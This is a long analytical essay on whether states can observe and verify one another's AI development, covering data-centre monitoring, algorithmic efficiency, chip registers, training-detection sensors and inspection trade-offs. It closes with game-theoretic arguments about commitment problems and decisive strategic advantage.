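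| Ease of copying | Every new weapon needs more fissile material and more factory work | Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them quickly and cheaply |
| Civilian use | Narrow, mainly electricity | Broad, on the same chips and often with the same models |
| Time from warning to use | About half an hour for an intercontinental missile in flight; usually years for a new arsenal | Up to two years while a rival builds a data centre; perhaps hours when it turns a finished model to a new purpose |
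| Does seeing the equipment reveal the capability? | Largely, because the number and type of missiles limit the damage they can do | Only loosely, because the same chips can train a strong model or a weak one, or just serve customers |

Many of these differences appear in the 43 works that Hatz reviewed. She also reports that Sastry and colleagues, who favour controlling AI through its chips, accept that chips are harder to detect than uranium. They add that releasing a model's weights, which anyone can then copy, has no direct nuclear parallel.

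The nuclear arsenals in the table are only partly visible. Navies hide their missile submarines so that an enemy can't destroy them all at once. But a rival can still count the submarines in shipyards and harbours, and it needs their number, not their position, to know whether a limit is holding. The closest AI equivalent of a shipyard is a data centre, but nobody outside can count the models that leave it.

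### What observers can learn about data centres

Those who expect AI to be observable usually reply that frontier developers need enormous buildings. The best public measurements come from *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI. In November 2026, the largest site was New Carlisle, used by Anthropic and Amazon, whose computing equipment could draw about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 could draw about 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Abilene site about 824. San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

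Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Nobody can hide a building project on that scale from satellites.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) shows how much outsiders can learn about a site in a country that discloses little. Horinger is a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. Satellite pictures and public records show that the land was cleared in October 2023. By June 2025, the first building was structurally complete, and coloured streaks over its cooling towers showed that the fans were turning, so Epoch AI judged that it was operating. For a later building, the evidence included cars parked at the front. Epoch AI could also distinguish the probable AI buildings from the others, because one of the site's three zones lacks the cooling that AI chips need. The first building took about 20 months, which gives a rival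 government ample warning.

But all of this evidence concerns electricity and heat. Epoch AI had to estimate which chips Horinger contains, and photographs of cooling fans don't show what the chips are working on. Epoch AI's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time, so a site that it puts at 200 megawatts could easily draw between about 140 and 280. That margin would make it hard to verify compliance with a treaty limit of 200 megawatts.

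Coverage is a bigger weakness. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 45 per cent of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 78 per cent. According to Globaia's *The Build-out*, which uses the same data, only three of the 86 tracked sites are Chinese, because open sources can verify so little there. Intelligence agencies presumably do better, because they have spies and better satellites. Observers can also estimate capacity from the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a database that uses customs and production records to estimate which countries have the chips. This method gives national totals, but it can't show where in a country the chips are or who is using them.

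Even a correct count of chips doesn't show what they are for. TechNode (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at another site in Inner Mongolia. People familiar with the plan told reporters that the chips are for inference, which means running finished models for users, and that DeepSeek has no current plans to train models on them. An American analyst couldn't learn this from satellite images of the building, and might conclude that DeepSeek was preparing a very large training run. DeepSeek could also change its plans without altering the building. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* concludes that the American government can't know how China uses its computing power without something like a rule that makes sellers identify their customers.

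### How quickly a training run can shrink

Large sites are useful to an observer only as long as dangerous training needs them. A worked example with hypothetical figures shows how quickly this could change.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on chips that each deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The training takes 1.25 × 10¹² chip-seconds. To finish in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the developer needs about 145,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, including its share of the supporting equipment, the run draws about 200 megawatts.

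The assumed speed is reasonable. Analysts often measure computing power in units of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Epoch AI's figures for Horinger imply that each H100-equivalent peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 8-bit numbers. Developers often train with 16-bit numbers, at about half that speed. The example therefore assumes that the chips do useful work at about 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak. Real runs fall well below the peak because they lose time to waiting and moving data.

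The power figure is less certain. xAI's Colossus, the leading system in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts a chip. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. Colossus 2 seems to use only about 0.8, based on Epoch AI's estimate that Horinger has 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Across that range, the example run would draw between 120 and 300 megawatts, which would still require a large site. Epoch AI reports that the largest data centre in the world in September 2024 had the computing power of 100,000 H100s, so no single site could have finished this run in 100 days.

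Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. If efficiency triples each year, the same result two years later takes a ninth of the computing, or about 16,000 chips and 22 megawatts. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, the same result takes a thirty-sixth, or about 4,000 chips and 6 megawatts.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. That is an improvement of 2.8 times a year, so threefold is close to the central estimate. Sixfold is a little above the fast end of the range, which is about 5.3 times. At the slow end, about 1.8 times, the run would still need only about 44,000 chips and 62 megawatts after two years. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text,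 and their data stop in 2023, so today's rate could be different.

Epoch AI mostly tracks sites that will reach at least 100 megawatts, and warns that smaller ones are harder to find. Shrinking threefold a year, the example run would fall below that line in about eight months, or sooner with better chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the world total above 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026. The original run would use about 1 per cent of that. The 16,000-chip version would use about 0.1 per cent, and could occupy a small part of a site that everyone already knows about.

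How much this matters depends on what a government fears. If it fears a particular ability, such as help with designing a pathogen, it has to watch smaller and smaller sites every year and will eventually fail. If it fears that a rival will pull ahead of everyone else, its task is easier, because a rival that wants the best model in the world will probably apply the same ninefold improvement at its largest site. Governments could therefore remain able to check compliance with a limit on very large training runs for years, even as the limit became less useful against any fixed danger.

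### False alarms and missed breakthroughs

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold is pessimistic about how well states can see each other's AI capabilities. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he criticises Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal that states deter each other from seeking sole control of superintelligence by threatening sabotage. His objections also apply to agreed restraint, because it depends on what each side can see.

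Arnold thinks computing power, chips and data centres are poor proxies for progress. New algorithms, new model designs and better use of data may matter as much, and satellites can't see any of them. His main example is R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. It competed with leading American models, although DeepSeek had developed it with much less money and equipment. Arnold quotes The Cipher Brief, which reported that senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised by R1, as were many leading American developers.

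The R1 episode is good evidence that counting chips can mislead, but weaker evidence that DeepSeek's progress was invisible. In December 2024, DeepSeek had published a technical report on V3, the model on which it built R1, disclosing that it trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 chips. Anyone in Washington could have read the report, so the surprise came partly from inattention. But the information was available only because DeepSeek chose to publish it. Otherwise, foreign analysts would have learned very little from a cluster of 2,048 chips.

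Arnold also worries that a developer might make a sudden breakthrough and use it, or lose control of it, before a rival clearly understands what happened. Long construction times, such as the 20 months Huawei took to put up a building, give rivals no warning if the important change happens inside a building that is already running. How serious this is depends on whether AI can advance in days or weeks once it reaches some critical point, which nobody knows. Even so, an agreement that works only if progress stays gradual is a gamble, because each side has to worry that the other will make a breakthrough first.

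He adds that frontier model development is spread over at least a dozen American companies, several of them with more than one site, and others in allied European countries. The United States and China also differ in how well they can observe each other. Security at American companies has been lax, which makes them easier for Chinese spies to enter, while Chinese companies have close ties to a state that watches its own people closely. In other respects the Americans can see more, because leading Chinese companies increasingly publish their models' weights. Unequal observation is a particular problem for mutual restraint, because the side that sees less has to take more on trust.

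Spying can reveal some of what satellites miss, but Arnold warns that it can also start the conflict it was meant to prevent. A spy who can judge a rival's progress can probably also steal its methods, and the rival can't tell which the spy came to do. The Americans and the Soviets learned to tolerate some of each other's spying, but Arnold says a few botched missions still nearly led to dangerous escalation. A government that wants to avoid sabotage may also spread false evidence that its programme is behind.

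All of these problems can lead a government to miss real cheating or to see cheating that isn't there. In Arnold's example of a false alarm, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and prepares an attack, but China is only planning a national cloud computing service.

False alarms can outnumber real ones even when the intelligence is fairly good. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is cheating this year, and that a warning sign appears 90 per cent of the time if the rival is cheating and 20 per cent of the time if it isn't. When the sign appears, the chance that the rival is cheating is 0.045/(0.045 + 0.19), or about 19 per cent, so roughly four alarms in five would be false. If a government left the agreement at every alarm, there would soon be no agreement, but if it ignored every alarm, it would miss real cheating.

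### What companies reveal themselves

AI developers sell their products, which gives observers a large advantage they never had with nuclear weapons. Vaynman and Volpe expect breakthroughs to be fairly visible to other companies and governments, because companies have strong commercial reasons to publicise them. A foreign government can often buy access to a rival country's best public model and test it for as long as it likes. If the model is open-weight, the government can download the weights.

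For released models, then, states can see AI capabilities better than they can see nuclear ones. A company can usually do at least as much as its public models can, so these give states a minimum estimate of its capabilities. The size of its data centres gives a rough maximum, because algorithms improve and some sites go unnoticed. States have more difficulty seeing what lies between these estimates, including models that a company uses only internally or builds for its government. Vaynman and Volpe themselves point out that an open commercial business can be cover for military work.

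This openness is also voluntary. Companies publish because it attracts customers and recruits, and governments allow it because they don't yet treat most of the work as secret. A government that came to believe AI would decide the balance of power would have good reason to stop companies from publishing, so rivals might no longer be able to see each other's capabilities just when restraint mattered most.

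An AI project's secrets would probably leak. Hatz cites Toby Ord's account of how Soviet spies got through the security of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. Ord infers that rivals would stay close behind an AI project with similar security. But a spy's report is less useful for upholding an agreement than a satellite photograph that anyone can check. A government that learns of cheating from a source inside a rival's laboratory may be unable to tell its allies how it knows, or to accuse the rival publicly, without exposing the source.

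## How could AI restraint be verified, and at what cost?

Verification means the two sides agree on procedures for showing each other that they are keeping a limit, so neither has to rely on spies and satellites alone.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, suggests that the United States and China require their developers to declare in advance any training run above an agreed size, and ban any such run that is undeclared or unmonitored. The rule wouldn't stop anyone from building a better model, but it would give each government warning of what the other was building. Daley assumes, but doesn't claim to have shown, that both governments want this warning.

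Suppose the agreed size is 10²⁶ FLOP. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 100,000 chips reach that total in 29 days, 10,000 in about 290 days, and 1,000 in almost eight years. An agreement at this level therefore has to account for every collection of roughly 10,000 chips or more, and for smaller collections that one owner could combine.

The governments would have to establish how many chips exist, where they are, what they computed, and whether anyone is hiding more. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the American research organisation RAND, points out that a cheat will choose whichever check is easiest to beat. If three checks would each catch a violation 95 per cent of the time and a fourth only 30 per cent, the four together will catch about 30 per cent of violations, because cheats will choose the fourth.

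### Counting and locating the chips

A chip register would record the owner and location of every AI chip, from the factory to the data centre to the scrapyard, and inspectors would check that the entries were true. Yonadav Shavit set out much of this approach in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), and later proposals build on it.

Inspectors can check a random sample of the listed chips instead of every one. If a share f of the listed chips is missing, k random checks will find at least one missing chip with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. When 1 per cent are missing, 300 checks will find at least one about 95 per cent of the time, whether the register lists 100,000 chips or ten million.

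New chips are the easier part to monitor because inspectors would have few factories to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. An agreement with China would also need access to whichever factories make Huawei's chips.

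Chips already sold are harder to register. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Chinese owners have about 1.1 million, and most of the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Most of those probably do ordinary work for small companies, but a single owner with all of them could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three days.

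### Checking what the chips computed

A register of chips can't show what the chips are doing. Engineers could try to find out by taking measurements inside them, on the network cables or in the power supply.

The most direct method is to have each chip keep its own records. Secure boot makes a chip run only approved system software, and that software could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a given model. A verifier with a full set of certificates could add up the operations in a training run with little error. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have already built or announced related security features, and AISI has used some in a pilot with Anthropic to test a model without exposing its secrets.

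However, the chip's owner has a reason to tamper with it. Baker and colleagues doubt that present chips would resist a determined state. They mention a graduate student who used a laptop to break one of Intel's highly certified security features in 2020. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after selling the chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Each government would also have to trust chips that its rival's companies had designed.

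Some engineers want to go further and build chips that stop working without a current licence, so that a hidden data centre would soon be useless. But whoever issued the licences could also switch off another country's AI industry, which is the sort of unchecked power that Deudney fears in a hierarchy. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. Alternatively, the verifier could see every licence but be unable to refuse one. Either arrangement would bring licensing closer to negarchy, but would also slow enforcement.

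Separate devices avoid the need to trust a rival's chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies a gateway that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would turn each piece of traffic into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the original but doesn't reveal its contents. The verifier would keep the hashes and the operator would keep the traffic. Later the verifier could pick hashes at random and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, where computers would repeat the work and check whether the declared model had produced the data. As with the register, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing an operator who misreports one record in a thousand.

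The gateway also protects the operator. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the operator can confirm that only hashes leave the building.

The gateway would make it hard to send the results of a secret run out through the cables, but it wouldn't stop the run itself. It also relies on physical monitoring to make sure nobody lays another cable or walks out with a disk. The gateway is still only a design, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months.

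Work on power sensors is further along. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program learned to recognise the declared work, which was either running a finished model or sitting idle, and flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. On a separate test day it caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

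Earlier systems learned from examples of training, and some did badly against tricks that weren't in those examples. Kimpson reports that one by Gargiulo and Kulp recognised training with 97 per cent accuracy on unfamiliar types of model. Its detection rate fell to between 48 and 88 per cent when the operator diluted a form of training that adjusts only a small part of a model, although a second test raised the rate to at least 98 per cent. The performance of another system, by Rahman and Tajdari, fell from 98 to 43 per cent against a similar trick.

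A different weakness of Kimpson's method is its sample of declared work. If inspectors forget to record one kind of permitted work, the monitor raises almost constant alarms, so the mistake is obvious. But an operator who slips some training into the sample can make the monitor miss disguised training. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to a calibration sample of 340 windows, detection of one disguise fell to zero with no increase in false alarms. Inspectors would therefore have to control the chips while recording the sample.

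The trial used one chip and a very small model, and the operator didn't adapt its tricks to the detector. If 100,000 chips each produced a false alarm every 8.8 hours, there would be more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A verifier looking for a large training run could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when thousands of chips raised alarms at the same time, but a trial on a single chip can't show how well that would work. The sensor also can't distinguish a permitted training run from one so large that it must be declared.

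A developer could let a verifier check the size of a training run by saving copies of the model at intervals and recording the code and data used between them. The verifier could then repeat randomly chosen stretches of the training and see whether the results roughly matched. Baker and colleagues warn that developers may be able to forge records of training that never happened, so the verifier would need further tests.

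The verifier also needs somewhere to repeat the work. The usual proposal is a "trusted cluster", a small-scale form of mutual restraint in which the verifier supplies and guards the computers while the developer's side controls everything that leaves the building. This lets the verifier rely on the result and the developer keep its model from being stolen.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged that states couldn't yet verify rules on computation in data centres but could do so after five years of serious effort. They based this estimate on pessimistic assumptions, including that developers would learn to spread training over many small sites with little loss. The sensor trials of 2026 are encouraging about one component, but they are much too small to show that the work would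 now take two years instead of five.

### Looking for a hidden stock

Chip records, gateways and sensors can monitor only declared or discovered chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as training comes to require less computing power.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, largely by their cooling equipment. They acknowledge that this figure rests on a single analysis, whose image classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed every smaller one. A site with 1,000 chips uses the same kind of cooling as a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. They can't rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which is enough for a secret training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in one to ten months.

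Nuclear inspectors had the same problem. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), the International Atomic Energy Agency at first concentrated on sites that governments had declared. It repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. Many governments then gave inspectors wider powers to visit suspect sites, and these visits often followed a tip from a national intelligence agency. Baker finds no known major failures in the strongest verification systems for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, limiting American and Russian arsenals, and banning nuclear tests. That is a good record, although it would not include undetected violations.

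AI inspectors would also need the right to visit a suspect building at short notice, and someone to tell them which building to visit. The people who work on a secret project are the most likely to know. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to Gemini. If a secret project had 287 workers, and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, there would be a 94 per cent chance that at least one would report it. With 20 workers, the chance would be 18 per cent.

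A protected whistleblower programme is meant to make each person more likely to report a violation. It could offer anonymity, rewards and regular meetings with foreign inspectors, so that a government couldn't easily silence its own staff. Inspectors could also interview employees and look for inconsistencies in what they say. Neither method needs new technology, and governments could start on both soon. But a violator can weaken both by using a small, carefully chosen team and watching it closely. Baker and colleagues add that AI may reduce the number of people a project needs, which would make secrets easier to keep.

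National intelligence agencies already do this work without anyone's permission. They may be the only protection against a government that refuses all inspections. Smaller countries with weak agencies could rely on the United States to catch China cheating and on China to catch the United States, since each would want to. But they would have to take accusations partly on trust, and either power might have reasons to exaggerate or keep quiet.

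A working register would make hidden chips less important over time. If every new chip went into a monitored building, the declared stock would grow while any secret stock became outdated, with no new chips to replenish it. Hidden chips would pose the greatest danger in the agreement's first few years, before the inspectors had much experience.

### What inspections give away

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have a well-known explanation of why arms control is so rare. As Daley summarises it, a state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses in the rival that the state could exploit in a later war. An inspector who measures a training run may learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and which buildings serve the armed forces.

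Engineers can sometimes design a test that shows compliance without revealing secrets. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Inspectors told them apart with a neutron detector, which caused little disruption. Fujimoto and Benz say that AI has no comparable physical test for whether a system will do harm. They are right about harm, but a rule about the size of a training run can be checked without such a test, because large runs leave physical traces such as the current in a cable.

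Daley argues that in AI these familiar problems make each other worse. A government that fears spying restricts the data it hands over, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country use this doubt to demand more access, which makes the first government more afraid of spying. Better AI speeds this up because it helps a verifier not only find cheating but also draw conclusions from records that look harmless. For example, a series of reports on chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. The inspected government also has to worry about what future AI systems could learn from data its rival has stored.

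Better monitoring could make an agreement unworkable, as a toy example shows. Suppose the verifier needs eight inspections a year to be confident, each inspection reveals one unit of secrets, and the inspected state will tolerate losing ten units a year. Anything from eight to ten inspections suits both sides. If better analysis then cuts the number the verifier needs to six but doubles what each inspection reveals, six inspections would reveal twelve units, and no number would suit both sides. If each inspection had revealed only a tenth more, anything from six to nine would have suited both sides.

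So the argument depends on whether AI improves detection faster than it improves spying, and Daley offers no measurement of either. He shows that better monitoring can make agreement harder, which undermines the common hope that technology alone will solve the problem, but he doesn't show that the problem must get worse.

His main proposal, which he calls filterability, is that monitoring should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and that the inspected side should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Cankaya and colleagues' gateway is a good attempt at this, because the operator gets a copy of everything the verifier receives. Kimpson's sensor does less well as it stands, because the verifier gets a continuous record of when the chip is busy. A sealed on-site computer could analyse the current and send out only the alarms.

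Daley says it is still conjecture that any such filter would work against a hostile state. No filter can stop an intelligence agency from combining what it learns with satellite pictures, job advertisements and purchase records.

### How much checking is enough?

In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered to accept three inspections a year on its territory to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests. The United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because underground tests couldn't always be distinguished from earthquakes using instruments alone. They never agreed on a complete ban, and that year's Limited Test Ban Treaty didn't cover underground tests.

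Daley points out that neither number came from a scientist. An example shows why neither could have. Suppose instruments recorded 20 suspicious tremors a year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors chose among them at random. Three inspections would have a 15 per cent chance of finding the test, and seven would have a 35 per cent chance. A 15 per cent risk deters a government only if exposure would harm it about six times as much as the test would benefit it. At 35 per cent, the harm need only be about twice the benefit. Choosing between three and seven therefore requires judging how badly the other side wants to cheat and how much it fears exposure, which seismographs can't measure.

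Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which Daley draws on, describes how politicians used the remaining doubt about detecting secret tests. A country could muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a test ban made the assumptions most favourable to a cheater and argued that any chance of evasion was unacceptable. Supporters stressed how difficult this was to do and the consequences for a country caught trying. Both sides had scientific support, but the science didn't determine how much risk to accept.

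The same dispute could easily arise over Daley's sample rule. An opponent could say, correctly, that inspectors would probably miss 1,000 hidden chips. A supporter could reply that 1,000 chips would take nearly eight years to finish the run. The opponent could then say that better algorithms will shorten that time, and the two would argue about how much.

Daley wants scientists from both countries to test monitoring systems together before their governments harden their positions. The scientists would agree beforehand which kinds of cheating to try, and would publish error ranges without explaining how to evade the monitors. The Group of Scientific Experts is a precedent. It spent two decades developing methods that governments later used to verify the comprehensive test ban, though AI would need results much faster. Joint tests won't stop people from exaggerating doubts about monitoring,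 but those people would at least have to dispute the published error ranges.

Baker draws a more hopeful lesson from the nuclear record, in which all the strongest inspection systems followed weaker ones. The superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range missiles, which mattered more to them. He recommends starting with a limited inspection system for AI whose powers governments can expand quickly if they become frightened. By his rough calculation, inspecting chips would cost no more than the nuclear inspections states already accept, provided that the rules cover only large-scale training and that engineers first develop secure and affordable ways to check the chips.

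Even a well-verified agreement may not last. Baker counts New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, among the best-verified agreements, and it expired in February 2026.

### What limits on training leave uncovered

Even perfect verification of a rule on training might detect a violation too late. Once a developer has trained and copied a model, discovering the violation doesn't undo it. If a forbidden run uses 100,000 chips, the verifier has about a month to notice it, demand an explanation, visit the site and get governments to respond. A sensor that raises an alarm within seconds can help the verifier act in time, while hashes that an auditor examines months later are useful mainly as a deterrent.

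Most of these methods also don't cover small-scale activity. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that uses thousands of chips for months, partly to protect ordinary users from intrusion. They accept that a few copies of a powerful model could still be dangerous. Harack and colleagues expect rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain hard to verify even after five years of effort, because armed forces won't let foreigners examine how their weapons behave.

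The biggest gap is that developers can make a model more capable after training it. Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before they answer, and they often do better with more computation. If a permitted model needs 10¹² operations per word, its owner could spend 10²⁶ operations on 100 trillion words of reasoning about how to design a weapon, for example, and have no training run to declare. Daley therefore describes training compute as a useful early warning for now, but not a permanent measure of capability.

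Governments could extend the rule to large-scale use of AI models. Baker and colleagues think much of the same equipment would work, since a verifier can recompute a sample of a model's answers as well as a sample of its training. But the records would then contain customers' questions and intelligence agencies' work, which are far more sensitive than the size of a training run.

Another option is to test what the models can do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) lists certified tests of models as a goal, alongside locating chips and ruling out large-scale training. Testing addresses the danger more directly than counting operations does, but its value depends on the quality of the questions, and each government would have to believe that its rival had handed over its best model.

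## Will a state that is ahead accept restraint?

Inspectors can tell governments whether others are keeping a limit, but they can't give the strongest government a reason to accept one. A leading state may agree that limits would make everyone safer and still prefer them to apply only to its rivals.

Few states can build the most capable models, which makes an agreement among them more likely to hold. Suppose each party has a 95 per cent chance of keeping the agreement in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all of them keep it that year is 90 per cent with two parties and 36 per cent with 20.

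One state can be far ahead of all the rest in capability. Mutual restraint depends on each party being able to hurt the others or hold them back, so a state that nobody can hurt lacks this reason to keep its word. In Deudney's terms, its rivals then live under hierarchy, however well it behaves.

### Who is ahead, and by how much

The United States has the most computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that in March 2025 the United States hosted about 75 per cent of the computing performance in the paper's sample and China about 15 per cent, though the sample covered only a minority of the world's AI computing. The largest known sites in November 2026 were also American, but outsiders can verify little about sites in China, so the gap may be smaller than it appears.

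The American lead in AI depends on foreign companies that their governments could restrict, chiefly those making processors in Taiwan, chip-printing machines in the Netherlands and fast memory in South Korea. Those governments are unlikely to use this power against Washington while they depend on it for protection, but the power is still a check that a state making everything at home would not face.

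The American lead looks shorter in finished models, at least for hacking and for the models that companies choose to release. American companies built the models that did best in the hacking tests described earlier, but Chinese developers publish many of the leading open-weight models, which were only months behind closed ones in AISI's tests.

A small lead might still grow if the leader's AI systems help it build better ones faster than its rivals can. How much a lead of a few months matters depends on what the leader could do with it.

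### Could AI confer a decisive strategic advantage?

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines a decisive strategic advantage as a state's ability to get the outcomes it wants across every kind of power, and to sustain that position indefinitely. A country whose drones win every battle for two years doesn't meet this definition if its rivals then catch up.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that states with superintelligence would completely dominate those without it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out that such dominance requires a very rapid leap in military power, because rivals could match a gradual improvement with their own. AI would also have to stop a nuclear-armed rival from retaliating.

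Many people doubt that AI could prevent retaliation. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026), Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Lalwani, a former White House official, say they think AI probably won't end deterrence, but that if it did, one state could threaten and dominate its adversaries unchallenged.

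Fearon doubts that AI could deliver a disarming strike or a near-perfect missile defence. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he concludes that even massive economic growth from AI wouldn't let a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival, because size matters little against nuclear weapons. His example is North Korea, which has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy. Its nuclear weapons let it deter an invasion alone, whereas it would otherwise need a powerful ally to survive a determined attack by a major power.

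He compares conflicts between major powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, and conflicts since then to auctions. A stronger wrestler can throw a weaker one even if the weaker one cares more about winning. In a nuclear crisis, each side "bids" by running a greater risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state that cares more can outbid a stronger one.

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large enough AI lead could change this. A first strike that crippled the enemy's nuclear forces could start and end a war within hours, leaving the enemy at the attacker's mercy.

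Much of this dispute is about timing. Fearon accepts that AI could improve the odds of a first strike against a state that leaves its forces as they are. He expects that state to respond, but says its speed would depend on its politics and organisation. A state that needs five years to protect its missiles is vulnerable if the threat arrives in two. But the attacker would also face delays in turning designs into weapons. A large nuclear power therefore seems unlikely to become suddenly and completely safe from another's retaliation, though a state with a small arsenal has less margin for error.

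Deudney thinks nuclear weapons make anarchy intolerable, but if Fearon is right, they might also stop a leading AI power from subjugating its main rivals. They would be much less useful for holding the leader to a limit on training runs, because few governments would believe a threat of nuclear war over an undeclared data centre.

### Why a rival might not believe a promise

A state that expects to pull ahead would have trouble making a credible promise not to abuse its position, because it will be much stronger when the time comes to keep the promise. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that both states might prefer such a guarantee to fighting, but know that it would be worthless once the rising state was dominant. The declining state may then start a preventive war because it expects to be much weaker later.

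Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that scholars had focused too much on the idea that states fight because they lack information about each other. A commitment problem can cause a war even when each side knows everything about the other's strength and aims, so better inspections can't solve it on their own.

Suppose, for example, that two states divide a prize worth 1 in each period, and each period counts for 0.9 as much as the one before. Holding the whole prize for ever is therefore worth 10. War permanently gives the winner the whole prize but reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 per period. If the two states are evenly matched today, war gives the declining state an average of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 per period, or 4.0 in total.

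Now suppose that the rival's chance of winning will rise from 50 to 90 per cent next period. By fighting then, the rival could get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 per period, worth 8. It won't settle for less, so the declining state can expect at most 2 from next period onwards. Even if the rival lets it have the whole prize today, peace is worth at most

1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8

War now is worth 4.0 to the declining state, so it attacks. Both states would do better if the rival could commit to being generous later, but nothing makes it keep that promise.

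If the rival's chance will rise only to 55 per cent, the declining state can still get 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35 per period by fighting later, worth 3.5. The rival has to offer it at least that much to avoid a war. If the declining state also has the whole prize today, peace is worth at least

1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15

which is better than war. With these costs, a deal is always possible if the rival's chance rises to less than about 57 per cent, and never possible if it rises above about 77 per cent. In between, it depends on how the two would bargain later.

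The speed of the change matters as much as its size. If the rival's chance of winning rises from 50 to 90 per cent in eight equal steps, the rival can keep the peace at every step through concessions. It would have to give up 0.85 of the prize in the first period, falling to 0.5 in the eighth. A sudden jump rules this out, because no single period's prize is large enough to compensate the declining state.

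Kreps argues that a faster and more transparent race might be safer because it would shorten the ambiguous period before artificial general intelligence. Less ambiguity should prevent some wars that start from mistakes. But if a faster race also makes power shift more quickly, it worsens the commitment problem. The transparency she recommends would help even without a faster race.

### How a leader could demonstrate restraint

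Patell and Guest study how the United States could make such a promise believable. They define restraint as a decision not to threaten the survival of other states, even if AI made it easy to do so. The United States could keep its lead but would limit how it used that lead. They argue that this strategy is in the country's own interest, because a war with a near-equal would do great harm even to the winner. At times during the Cold War, the United States likewise designed its nuclear forces for stability, even though this somewhat reduced its ability to win a nuclear war.

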